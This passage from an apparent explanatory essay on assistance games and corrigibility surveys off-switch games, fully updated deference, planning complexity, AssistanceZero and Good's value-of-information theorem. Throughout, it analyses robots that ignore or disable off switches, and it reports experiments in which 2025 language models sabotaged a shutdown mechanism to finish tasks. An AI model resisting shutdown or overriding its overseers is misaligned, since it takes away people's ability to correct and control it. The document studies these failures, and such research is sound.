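| same, with a large reward for shutting down | shuts down, but so do working robots | no, 0 |
| same, with a reward equal to what it would have got by carrying on, if going around costs a little | shuts down | yes, 0.9 |
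| same equal reward, if going around gains a little | goes around it | no |

Carey chose these numbers to make his point, so they aren't evidence of how often real systems have such errors. But his example shows that the guarantees from Hadfield-Menell et al. and Milli et al. no longer apply in the situation an off switch is meant for. Both guarantees assume that the robot has the right posterior. A robot with a sign error never reaches that posterior, however much it observes, because it connects θ to reward in the wrong way. Carey adds that a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate can cause similar problems.

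### When the error is about the world

The burn-in test compares the person's orders with the robot's predictions, but the robot describes both in its own terms. Carey points out that if a robot cannot tell two actions apart, it will pass the test and then misbehave.

Suppose a kitchen robot treats low and high heat as the same action, "heat the soup", and always uses high heat when it acts on its own. Its owner always orders low heat. For the first ten days her orders go straight to the stove, and the soup is fine. The robot records that she ordered "heat the soup" ten times, which is what it would have done, so it passes with a perfect score. From then on it burns the soup every day. Adding more features to its list of possible preferences would not help, because it gives low and high heat the same description. Carey notes that if the action it failed to distinguish were shutting down,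 the robot could forever ignore orders to shut down.

A wrong transition function can have the same effect, as in the example of Ana's rug. The robot that thinks the rug is safe values crossing it at 10 and going round by the hallway at 8, whatever Ana wants. If it could ask her before setting out, it would attribute the 12% chance that she chooses the hallway to slips, and so value asking at 9.76, less than the 10 for crossing. If she shouts "stop" as it steps on the rug, it learns nothing about θ and carries on. If she hates stains (θ = 20), crossing is actually worth 7, so she is right to stop it.

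This robot is as uncertain about θ as a designer would want. But uncertainty about the reward gives the robot a reason to defer only if it leaves the robot unsure which action is better, and its false belief about spills prevents that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew exactly what a person wanted might need an off switch, because the person might know a vital fact that the robot did not. The robot on the rug lacks such a fact and does not consider that it might.

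### Deference that wears off

A robot with no programming errors may still stop deferring as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If there are other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Suppose the tidying robot could find out for certain, with no loss of payoff, whether Ana still uses the papers. It could then throw out only what she doesn't want, which is worth 5. Deferring to her is worth 5 − 9ε, so the robot prefers to find out for itself if she ever makes mistakes.

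Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is uncertain only about which colour that is. Its makers try to shut it down, arguing that if they stay in charge the universe will at least contain plenty of the right colour. The AI asks them their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and has no further use for them. The example is deliberately extreme, but the argument also applies if the AI's final idea of what people want is only slightly wrong.

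The objection is that uncertainty protects people only while the AI has something left to learn from them. An AI that can foresee this may resist being switched off even earlier, so that it can finish learning and then act. Making its uncertainty permanent would not help. If a person's behaviour is evidence of what she wants, the AI can learn from it and stop being uncertain. Otherwise, her reaching for the off switch gives the AI no evidence that it should stop. Once it has learned all it can, it will act on the average of the rewards it still considers possible, as Ramachandran and Amir proved.

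Defenders of assistance games can reply that deference should fade as a robot learns, provided that its uncertainty is calibrated. A calibrated robot that is 99% sure is right 99% of the time. In Ana's study, if she errs 5% of the time, such a robot gains her 0.42 per box by not asking. If an AI's hypotheses include what people want and it weighs the evidence correctly, shutting it down would probably be a mistake by the time it stops deferring. On this view, the paperclip AI's problem is that it gave the truth a prior probability of zero, and full updating only exposed this.

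Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre that developed assistance games, made a related reply to Astral Codex Ten. Critics had said that asking an AI to learn human values just means programmers must get the rule for learning them right, instead of the values themselves. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down a correct algorithm is real progress even though it isn't the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he argued that if the rule is wrong, the AI will learn the wrong thing and then refuse to be shut down, and that nobody needs the off switch if the rule is perfect.

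Both sides are partly right, and they disagree mostly about what an off switch is for. The reply shows that a robot with a good model does no harm by deferring less. But its argument offers no protection against a bad model, which can leave a robot almost certain of something false, like the one that watched the fair coin. A robot that certain about a person's wishes would overrule her unless she almost never made mistakes, and more evidence would only make it more certain.

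### Reasons not to defer that a correct model leaves

Even a robot with a correct model may not defer to a person. It may know that she makes mistakes, as the driverless car knows about the toddler. It may also have more work to do, lose reward by asking questions, or know something that she does not. In all these cases, a robot that calculates correctly and shares her reward doesn't defer only when this is better for her on average.

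A robot may ignore an order to shut down if there are other tasks it could do. Suppose the tidying robot will work for 100 rounds and can sort papers or rearrange books in each. Each job is worth 10 or −8 per round to Ana, with even odds, and she never errs. The robot proposes sorting papers, and she replies "off". If her only possible replies are "yes" and "off", the robot learns that she doesn't want the papers sorted, but she may still want the books rearranged. Staying on and proposing that job next is worth 0.5 × 99 × 10 = 495 to the robot, and shutting down is worth 0, so it ignores the order.

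A third reply, "wait", removes the problem if Ana never errs. She would say "wait" if she wanted the other job done, so "off" now means she wants neither, and the robot has nothing to gain by staying on. But if she says "off" when she means "wait" 1% of the time, the robot still assigns about a 1% probability to her wanting the books rearranged. Over 99 rounds, that chance is worth about 9.8, so the robot stays on. This failure is fairly mild, since the robot leaves the papers alone and asks about another job. It would be serious if she were shutting the robot down for a reason its model did not include.

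People judge small steps more reliably than long plans, but a robot that asked before every step, such as picking up each mug, would be useless. In the original example, if Ana never errs, asking gains her 4 when the robot gives even odds but only 0.08 when it is 99% sure. If answering takes time and attention worth 0.1 to her, the robot that is 99% sure should throw the box out and accept that it will be wrong once in a hundred times. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that when communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person. It advises people who value their supervisory role not to penalise the robot for sending messages.

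A robot that doesn't ask Ana first can still put the box down if she objects. The off-switch game treats failing to ask and disabling the switch as the same move, but a designer might forbid only disabling the switch.

**Private knowledge.** Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the human and the assistant each see something that the other cannot. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The assistant has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

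| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code earns −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it earns 2. The pair then earns 1 on average. But both decisions are wrong for legacy code, which works on version 1.0 and fails on version 2.0. The assistant does best to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code, which raises the average to 7/4. So the assistant should not always defer to the person, even though she is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

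If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could decide correctly every time and the pair would earn 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the assistant can always defer if it can tell her everything it has seen, or if she already knows everything relevant that it knows.

Partial improvements can have the opposite effect. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best policy is to ask less often, and average earnings rise from 1 to 4/3. Adding one more message that the assistant can send can likewise take it from always asking to almost never asking. Better information never lowers what an optimal pair earns, but a designer who measures safety by how much the assistant defers could be misled in either direction.

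The same policy can be harmful if the assistant's model is wrong. Suppose that running legacy code on version 2.0 loses the pair 10, because it corrupts the disk. The person knows this, but the assistant thinks it loses them 1, so it still runs legacy code without asking. Even if the person works out that the assistant asks only about modern code, the pair earns −0.5 on average. If the assistant always asked, the person would refuse on both versions and they would earn 0. An observer who saw only that the assistant sometimes runs code without asking could not tell whether it was right to do so.

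### When forced choices look like mistakes

How much a robot defers to a person depends on how often it thinks the person is wrong, and it may count choices as mistakes when they aren't. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that this happens when people have to choose between options they can't compare. Such people have *incomplete* preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor consider the two equally good.

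Suppose Carla chooses between a cheap, slow train and an expensive, fast one. The cheap train scores 8 for price and 2 for speed, and the fast one scores 2 and 8. When she has to pick, she gives price a weight of 60% on seven days out of ten and 40% on the other three, so she takes the cheap train 70% of the time and the fast one 30% of the time.

A robot that assumes she has a single scale of value will conclude that the cheap train is better and that she makes a mistake on 30% of days. If it is certain of this, it will book the cheap train without asking her. If it allows for two scales, it can see that neither train is better than the other, so it has no grounds to overrule her. The paper proves that in this version of the game, deferring to a rational person is never a dominated choice.

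This failure comes from a wrong behavioural model. Letting people answer "I can't choose" when preference data is collected can make it less likely, though language model developers usually require a choice. But the argument is strongest against robots that are already overconfident. A robot that remained unsure which train she preferred might still ask, even if it assumed a single scale. The paper's simulations suggest how much this uncertainty matters. In 1,000 games, each with 30 noisy preferences to learn from, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Robots that approximated their uncertainty, even roughly, made nearly the same decisions as one that calculated it more exactly.

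### Putting the order to stop first

The same paper proposes that a robot should obey an order to shut down without weighing it against anything else. It cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models from 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models did this more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers normally put instructions that should take precedence.

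A finite bonus for obeying would not be enough. Suppose obeying earns 20 points and each unfinished task would have earned 5. A robot with three tasks left shuts down, but one with five left keeps working. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because every course of action that earned it would be worth the same. The paper instead recommends a *lexicographic* ranking, in which the robot first compares courses of action by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and considers its tasks only to break ties. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* applies similar priorities to five separate goals, including deference, keeping the off switch accessible and telling the truth, and bounds the value of the task itself. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction in the partially observable off-switch game.

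Such a ranking would stop a robot with Carey's sign error, since no mistake about the value of its task could outweigh the order to stop. Mistakes about the world are harder to rule out. To obey, the robot has to recognise the order and know which of its actions would carry it out. A robot that had a single category for "shut down" and "stand by" could rank obedience above everything else and still stay on. Carey would therefore use a separate module, instead of the robot's model, to watch for the order and override everything else. The module would be small enough for engineers to verify.

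## The cost of computing the robot's best policy

The module that Carey suggests only has to recognise an order to stop. Everything else a robot does comes from its policy, and even a robot with a correct model of the world and of the person may be unable to compute the best policy. In practice it has to approximate, and what researchers have proved about the best policy may not hold for the approximation.

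### Why exact planning is so expensive

How much computation planning takes depends heavily on who can see what. The table shows how hard it is to find the best plan for a limited number of steps.

| Problem | What the agents see | Complexity class | Time needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | one agent sees the full state | P-complete | at most a power of the problem's size |
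| POMDP | one agent sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | probably exponential |
| decentralised POMDP | two or more agents each see a different part | NEXP-complete | probably doubly exponential |

"Complete" means as hard as any problem in the class. If exponential time is 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, doubly exponential time is 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. For n = 5, exponential time is 32 steps and doubly exponential time is about 4.3 billion.

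*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proved the result in the last row. In the proof, two players who can't communicate each see one position on a board and name a tile for it. They lose a point if the two tiles could not both belong to a properly matched tiling of the whole board. Neither knows which position the other sees, so they can be sure of not losing a point only if they have agreed on a tiling of the whole board in advance. A position takes only a few bits to describe, so the board can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem.

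A CIRL game is easier to solve because it reduces to a POMDP, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that this POMDP has far more actions than the original game. Each of the coordinator's actions combines a robot action with a rule that gives the human an action for every value of θ. In Ana's kitchen, where the human and the robot have three actions each and θ has two values, the coordinator has 3² × 3 = 27 actions. With five actions each and ten values of θ, it has 5¹⁰ × 5, or about 49 million. An eleventh value raises this to about 244 million.

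### A shortcut that keeps the best policy

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through the human's rules. A rule for ten values of θ consists of ten separate choices, and a planner can make each one separately if it knows how the robot will respond. Their method works backwards from the last step:

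1. It considers a plan σ for the robot, which consists of an action now and a follow-up plan for each thing the human might do.
2. It has already worked out what each follow-up is worth under each θ.
3. For each θ, it finds the human action that leads to the best result.
4. It uses that action to calculate what σ is worth under that θ.

In symbols,

V(s, θ; σ) = R(s; θ) + γ max over aᴴ of [ Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) V(s′, θ; σ(aᴴ)) ]

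The sum runs over the possible next states s′, aᴿ is the robot's first action, and σ(aᴴ) is its follow-up to the human's action. This is a version of the *Bellman update*, the standard way to calculate values from the values one step later. In the example with ten values of θ, the update needs 50 comparisons for each state and plan, and the planner chooses among five robot actions instead of 49 million combinations.

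Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. They also show that the human doesn't have to be perfectly rational, because the planner can replace the maximum with any rule that turns the human's Q-values into action probabilities, including the noisily rational formula.

They tested the method on a cooking game in which the human wants one of several recipes and each player adds an ingredient or waits. With two ingredients, the planning times were:

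| Number of recipes | Standard exact method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

The number of robot plans still grows very fast with their length. If both players have five actions, there are 5 one-step plans. A two-step plan needs a follow-up for each of the human's five actions, so there are 5 × 5⁵ = 15,625 of them. There are about 5 × 10²¹ three-step plans, although a planner can discard many of them during planning.

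For larger games, Malik and colleagues combined their shortcut with two approximate methods. One calculates values only for a sample of the robot's possible beliefs. Its error is at most

(R_max − R_min) × ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest distance from any belief the robot could reach to the nearest one in the sample. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 100ε. To guarantee an error below 0.1, the sample would have to come within 0.001 of every reachable belief, which is impractical when θ has many values.

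The other method explores possible futures at random, and its values are guaranteed to approach the optimal ones only as the number of samples grows without limit. With four recipes, four ingredients and 30,000 samples, it earned 0.63 on average with the shortcut and 0.43 without it.

### When the robot expects a different person

An exact policy is optimal only if the human behaves as the robot's model predicts. Malik and colleagues tested what happens when the human doesn't, using a version with three ingredients and four recipes. The simulated humans were either teachers or literal people, who don't try to teach, and each kind was either perfectly or noisily rational. The table shows how often the human and robot made the right meal.

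| Real human | Robot assumes a rational teacher | Robot assumes a noisy teacher | Robot assumes a rational literal person | Robot assumes a noisy literal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rational teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| rational literal person | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| noisy literal person | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The human's behaviour affected success more than the robot's model of the human did. Averaged over the robot's assumptions, success fell from 94% with rational teachers to 41% with noisy literal people. Averaged over the humans, success ranged only from 66% to 77% across the robot's assumptions. The most harmful wrong assumption was treating a teacher as a noisy literal person, which reduced success by up to 25 percentage points.

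Small differences within a row are probably due to chance. In the third row, for example, the right model scored 70% and a wrong one 74%, although a robot that plans exactly with the right model can't do worse on average than one with the wrong model. The larger differences between noisy people follow the order in Milli and Dragan's theorem, from 97% for a teacher whose robot expects teaching down to 41% for a literal person whose robot expects teaching.

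Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people each cooked with two virtual robots, one that expected them to teach and one that did not. Overall, the difference in success was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The robot that expected teaching did significantly better with five recipes, but there was little difference with two to four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the robot that expected teaching. The researchers had told them which robot this was, so the study does not show that people teach without being prompted.

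In all these tests, both players knew what adding an ingredient does. A faster exact planner does not help a robot that is wrong about the dynamics, because it still computes the best policy for the wrong dynamics.

### Offering help one step at a time

Exact planning is still hard if we ignore the possibility of teaching. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) consider a person who follows a fixed policy that the assistant knows. They prove that finding the best way to help is PSPACE-complete even if the world is deterministic, because the person's actions can be random. In their proof, these actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological and look for more typical ones that are easier.

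In one of these, the assistant offers a shortcut before each of the person's steps, such as opening a door or suggesting a folder. The person accepts it if it suits their goal, and a bad offer carries no penalty. The assistant keeps a list of the goals it has not ruled out and offers the shortcut that suits the most probable group of them.

Each time the person rejects an offer, the total prior probability of the goals on the list falls by at least half. If the person's goal had a prior probability of 1/1,024, the assistant can therefore make at most ten bad offers. The average number of bad offers is at most the *entropy* of the prior, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how uncertain the assistant is at the start. If the prior is wrong, this limit rises by the KL divergence, in bits, from the true distribution of goals to the assistant's prior.

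This rule plans only one step ahead. Fern and colleagues prove that it is optimal if, for each goal, the person has exactly one acceptable action in each state. Otherwise, it is guaranteed only to make few bad offers.

That guarantee is more robust to a wrong prior than to a wrong behavioural model. The assistant rules out a goal as soon as the person takes an action that does not suit that goal, so a single slip can eliminate the true one. The guarantee also requires bad help to be harmless, which may be nearly true of a useless folder suggestion but is not true of spilling coffee on Ana's rug.

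### Revealing the goal with one action

In a July 2026 paper, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify games in which the robot can learn everything it needs to know from a single human action. In their example, a human adds one block to a tower of two, and then a robot adds another. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the robot gives shape A a 20% chance and assumes that the human ignores it. If she wants A, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants B, the side and the top are equally good. When the robot sees a block at the side, its belief in A rises only to

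0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%

The robot therefore puts its own block on top and completes B. If she had put hers on top, it would have put its block at the side and also completed B. Whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one-third, she can't get shape A even if she never makes a mistake.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with one extra round of reasoning:

1. Work out what a human who ignores the robot would do for each goal.
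2. Work out how a robot that expects this would respond, allowing it some random errors.
3. Work out the human's best action with that robot.
4. Interpret the real human's action as if she had chosen it in this way.

A human who wants B now puts her block on top, because this is less likely to make the robot think she wants A. The robot can therefore infer that a human who puts her block at the side wants A, and it adds the second block there.

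The result is an optimal policy pair for the whole game if three conditions hold:

- Each goal has its own signal, an action that is best for that goal and no other.
- Signalling is free, so the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.
- Both players are perfectly rational, the limit as β grows without bound.

The work grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions, which is 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 in the earlier example. But that example cannot meet the first condition, because five human actions can't give each of ten goals its own signal. The office game fails too, because θ can take infinitely many values there. The algorithm checks the first two conditions and reports when a game does not meet them.

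Real people do not meet the third condition. In the tower example, the robot starts with a 20% belief in A, and β = 1 for its errors in step 2. If the human also has β = 1, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in A to only 31%, so it still builds B. If the human has β = 3, the belief reaches 53%, just enough for the robot to build A.

The method also depends on people using the signals. Suppose people never make mistakes but act as though the robot were not learning, and 20% of them want A. Half of those who want B put their block at the side, so a robot that expects signals builds the wrong shape 40% of the time. The literal robot always builds B and is wrong 20% of the time. If everyone signals, the robot that expects signals is never wrong, while the literal robot is still wrong 20% of the time. Expecting signals is better in this example only if more than half of people use them.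 Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that expecting signals has another advantage even when the model of people is inaccurate, because it gives people more control over what the robot does. In this example, anyone who learns the code can get either shape.

### How close a fast method can get

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, also writing in July 2026, present an algorithm for repeated games that guarantees about 63% of the best possible reward. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless RP = NP, which computer scientists generally believe to be false.

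To see why the problem is hard, imagine a guest who has one of six equally likely wishes and can press one of two buttons. The assistant then brings one of three trays:

| Tray | Wishes it satisfies |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 |

With two buttons, the pair can use only two trays. If they start with the best single tray, A, and then add B or C, they satisfy five of the six wishes. Choosing B and C instead satisfies all six. With many trays and buttons, choosing the best set becomes the *maximum coverage* problem, for which guaranteeing more than 63% of the optimum is NP-hard.

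The 63% guarantee also requires that the sequence of wishes does not depend on what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning can fail if an adversary chooses each new wish after seeing the earlier rounds. Suppose there are three wishes and two buttons, and the players earn 1 when the assistant guesses the wish. For the assistant to guess a wish correctly more than half the time, it must interpret some button as that wish more than half the time. It can do this for only one wish per button, so it guesses at least one of the three correctly at most half the time, and the adversary picks that one. The players therefore earn at most 1/2 per round on average, while the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight would have earned at least 2/3, a difference of at least 1,667 over 10,000 rounds.

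With more wishes, the learners cannot guarantee even the 63% target. If there are ten wishes and nine buttons, the best fixed pair earns at least 0.9 per round, and 63% of that is 0.57, but the adversary can still limit the learners to 0.5. This is a worst case, since a person whose wishes change in response to the assistant is not usually trying to defeat it. However, a guarantee for a fixed sequence of wishes does not cover that person either.

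### An assistant for building houses

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) took on a much larger problem without a guarantee of optimality. They trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The building site has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block (counting air). The person sees a blueprint but the assistant does not. Each player has more than 20,000 actions, though usually only a few are possible at any moment. The pair gains a point for each correct block they place or wrong one they remove, and loses a point for each mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

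Laidlaw and colleagues first approximate the problem by fixing the human's behaviour in advance and training the assistant to respond to it. This leaves a single-agent problem, but PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, still did badly. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to place very few. Even the best version built only 7% of the house. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building to earn the points itself.

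AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts the block at each position and the human's next action. It also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates future reward. A search method adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, uses these predictions:

1. It picks a promising action for the assistant and draws a human action from the network's prediction.
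2. It calculates the next state and averages the reward over the predicted blocks.
3. It repeats this until it reaches a situation it has not yet examined, where the network estimates the remaining reward.
4. It updates its estimates for the actions that led there and starts again.

The assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often, and the network learns from the games it plays this way.

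The second approximation simplifies the assistant's belief. The network gives 11,000 probabilities, one for each block type at each position, instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. This is enough to calculate the expected reward for placing a single block, but it can't represent which blocks tend to occur together. If a roof is equally likely to be all wood or all stone, the network gives each material 50% at every position, as it would for a random mixture. Once someone places the first roof block, the network can change its predictions for the rest.

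The assistant also needed a realistic model of a human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of their behaviour. The one closest to the noisily rational model was the worst at predicting what people did. It completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while people completed 25%. A model that simply imitated people predicted their actions best but completed only 9%. The researchers chose a model that searches for useful actions but favours those that people would take. It completed 26%.

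With this simulated human, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. Another assistant, trained to imitate an expert human helper, built only 3% and reduced the human's actions by four. In a separate test with a simulated human, turning off the computationally intensive search after training made no difference, so the search may be needed only during training.

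Real participants then built the same house alone and with each of three helpers. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove similar ones.

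The study is good evidence that approximate solutions can be useful, but they lack the guarantees of the exact solution. The policy is not provably the best response even to the simulated human, and the off-switch result does not apply to a robot that may miscalculate the value of waiting. The search used the game's true rules, so the study did not test the effect of a wrong transition function. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the results do not show how well it would help someone build something else, such as a bridge.

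## Whether the case for an ideal Bayesian agent carries over to a bounded one

The Minecraft assistant learned from corrections, although no theorem guaranteed that it would. One might hope that such systems accept correction because they roughly imitate an ideal agent that has good reason to. The argument for this has three premises:

1. An ideal Bayesian agent that has the truth in its prior, and values what a person values, expects to gain from the information she provides, so it lets her correct it.
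2. A real system can come close to being such an agent.
3. A system that comes close to being such an agent also comes close to behaving like one.

If all three hold, a real system will usually accept correction.

### Why free information is worth having

Support for the first premise comes from a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Suppose an agent can either choose an action now or first learn which of several possible facts E is true. Good showed that

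Σ P(E) × (value of the best action given E) ≥ value of the best action now

The proof starts from the action that looks best now. That action will still be available after the agent learns E, and its expected value, averaged over the possible values of E, equals its expected value now. Choosing the best action for each value of E does at least as well on average.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Stuart Russell's in which an AI assistant, Rob, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. The hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking it is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first and Alice always answers correctly, she approves with 90% probability, and the hotel is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

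Good assumed that learning is free, meaning that it changes neither the available actions nor what their outcomes are worth. Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the conclusion is clearly false without such conditions. For example, someone who enjoys surprise parties is worse off if they find out about theirs in advance. Neth notes that Rob's question could change what Alice wants, and that Rob might have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy.

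### Listening without obeying

Good's theorem assumes that the agent can choose any action after seeing the evidence, whereas a robot that defers has to do what the person decides. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning in their off-switch game "exactly analogous" to the theorem. The difference does not matter if the person never errs, but Neth shows that any possibility of error makes it matter.

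Suppose there is a 2% chance that Alice's answer is wrong, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is fooling herself. Rob's options are then worth:

| What Rob does | Average value |
|---|---|
| books without asking | 40 |
| asks, then does what Alice says | 39.68 |
| asks, then does whatever seems best | 40 |

The last option is worth no more than booking at once because Rob would book even if Alice said no. After a "no", there is still a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. If she liked it, she would probably like it a lot, and if she disliked it, she would probably dislike it only slightly, so booking is worth about 2.8. Rob is willing to listen to Alice but not to obey her whenever her error rate is above about 1.2%.

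Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably ignore Alice if his prior is reasonable. But much of the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers would not have to specify exactly what people want. If deference depends on the prior, they have to specify a good prior instead, which may be just as hard.

### Agents that doubt their own reasoning

Good also assumed that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that a real agent could be certain of this. Exact and approximate Bayesian updating are both NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case. An advanced agent would also realise that its own machinery can fail.

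Suppose the robot tidying Ana's study is 90% sure that a box of papers is clutter. As before, throwing out clutter is worth 10 and throwing out papers she wants is worth −8, so throwing the box out is worth 8.2 on average. When asked, Ana gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If she says "keep them", the robot should become 50% sure that the papers are clutter, and throwing them out is still worth 1 on average. Her answer could not change what the robot should do, so hearing it is worth nothing.

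Now suppose the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that it will mistakenly treat her answer as certain. If it does, it will leave the box alone when she says "keep them", which she does 18% of the time, and lose 1. It therefore expects to lose 0.05 × 0.18 × 1 = 0.009 on average by hearing her answer, so it prefers not to hear it.

This loss is tiny, and it arises only because Ana's answer was already useless. If she were wrong only 5% of the time, a perfect Bayesian would do as she said, so treating her answer as certain would do no harm, and hearing it would be worth 0.31. Neth claims that, in general, any doubt about updating creates at least one situation in which the agent should refuse information. That rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that such situations are common. Neth replies that even one failure to defer could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and that nobody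 has shown such failures to be very unlikely.

The theorem can also fail for agents that do not maximize expected value. Designers might want a robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. One such robot starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each possible improvement by the square of its probability. Suppose it is only 10% sure that the papers are clutter and Ana is wrong 5% of the time. If it does what she says, it gets −8 with probability 4.5%, 10 with probability 9.5%, and 0 otherwise. It values this at

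−8 + 8 × 0.955² + 10 × 0.095² ≈ −0.61

The robot therefore leaves the box alone without asking, although a robot that maximized expected value would gain 0.59 by asking. Its caution about misleading answers does little harm here because the papers stay where they are, but it could do serious harm if leaving things alone were dangerous.

Neth sees a dilemma for anyone trying to prove that AI will be beneficial. They need strong assumptions to prove much, but agents that satisfy those assumptions may never exist. If they weaken the assumptions to cover agents that might exist, they can prove little.

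### A world that contains the agent

The second premise requires a real system to have at least roughly the right hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why a physical agent can't hold an exact model of its world. An agent larger than its environment could store a perfect copy of that environment, but a real agent is *embedded*, meaning it is part of the world it has to model. An exact model would have to include the agent in full detail, so it would be as big as the agent before it covered anything else.

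A robot with three bits of memory can be in eight states. A world that contains only this robot and a lamp has sixteen, because the lamp can be on or off in each of the robot's states, so even using all its memory, the robot cannot have a different state for every state of the world. Larger robots can use compact descriptions, just as the rules of chess fit on a page but allow more positions than anyone could list. But working out what such a description implies can take more computation than the robot has, and leaving out detail can make the model false.

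Even an agent with unlimited computation can have a misspecified world model if the world contains other agents. AIXI is an ideal Bayesian agent that gives some prior probability to every environment whose probabilities a computer program can approximate from below. No computer can run AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that when one AIXI meets another, the second is part of the first one's environment, so the true environment is not among the first one's hypotheses. Two ordinary robots could face a similar difficulty if each can model only agents simpler than itself, because neither could then model the other.

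An agent whose prior excludes the truth may still do well. Berk proved that in simple cases it settles on its least wrong hypothesis, which may be good enough for a task like carrying coffee. But Good's theorem uses the agent's own beliefs to calculate the value of information, so it shows only that the agent *expects* to gain from information. If the agent's hypotheses are false, it may actually lose.

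The robot that watched a fair coin considered only a 0.2 or a 0.6 chance of heads. With even odds on these two hypotheses, it puts the chance of heads at 0.4, so it would decline a ticket that costs 0.55 and pays 1 if the next toss is heads. After 100 tosses, it is almost sure that the chance is 0.6, so it would buy a ticket whenever it could, expecting to gain 0.05 each time. It would actually lose 0.05 each time on average, so it would have been better off without the information from the tosses.

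### What a bounded agent has not worked out

Even with the right hypotheses, an ideal Bayesian needs impossible amounts of computation. If A implies B, the rules of probability require B to be at least as probable as A, so every mathematical truth must have probability 1 from the start, a requirement called *logical omniscience*. Someone who can't calculate a distant digit of π might reasonably give a 10% chance that it is a 7, but an ideal Bayesian that knows the definition of π must assign 0% or 100%.

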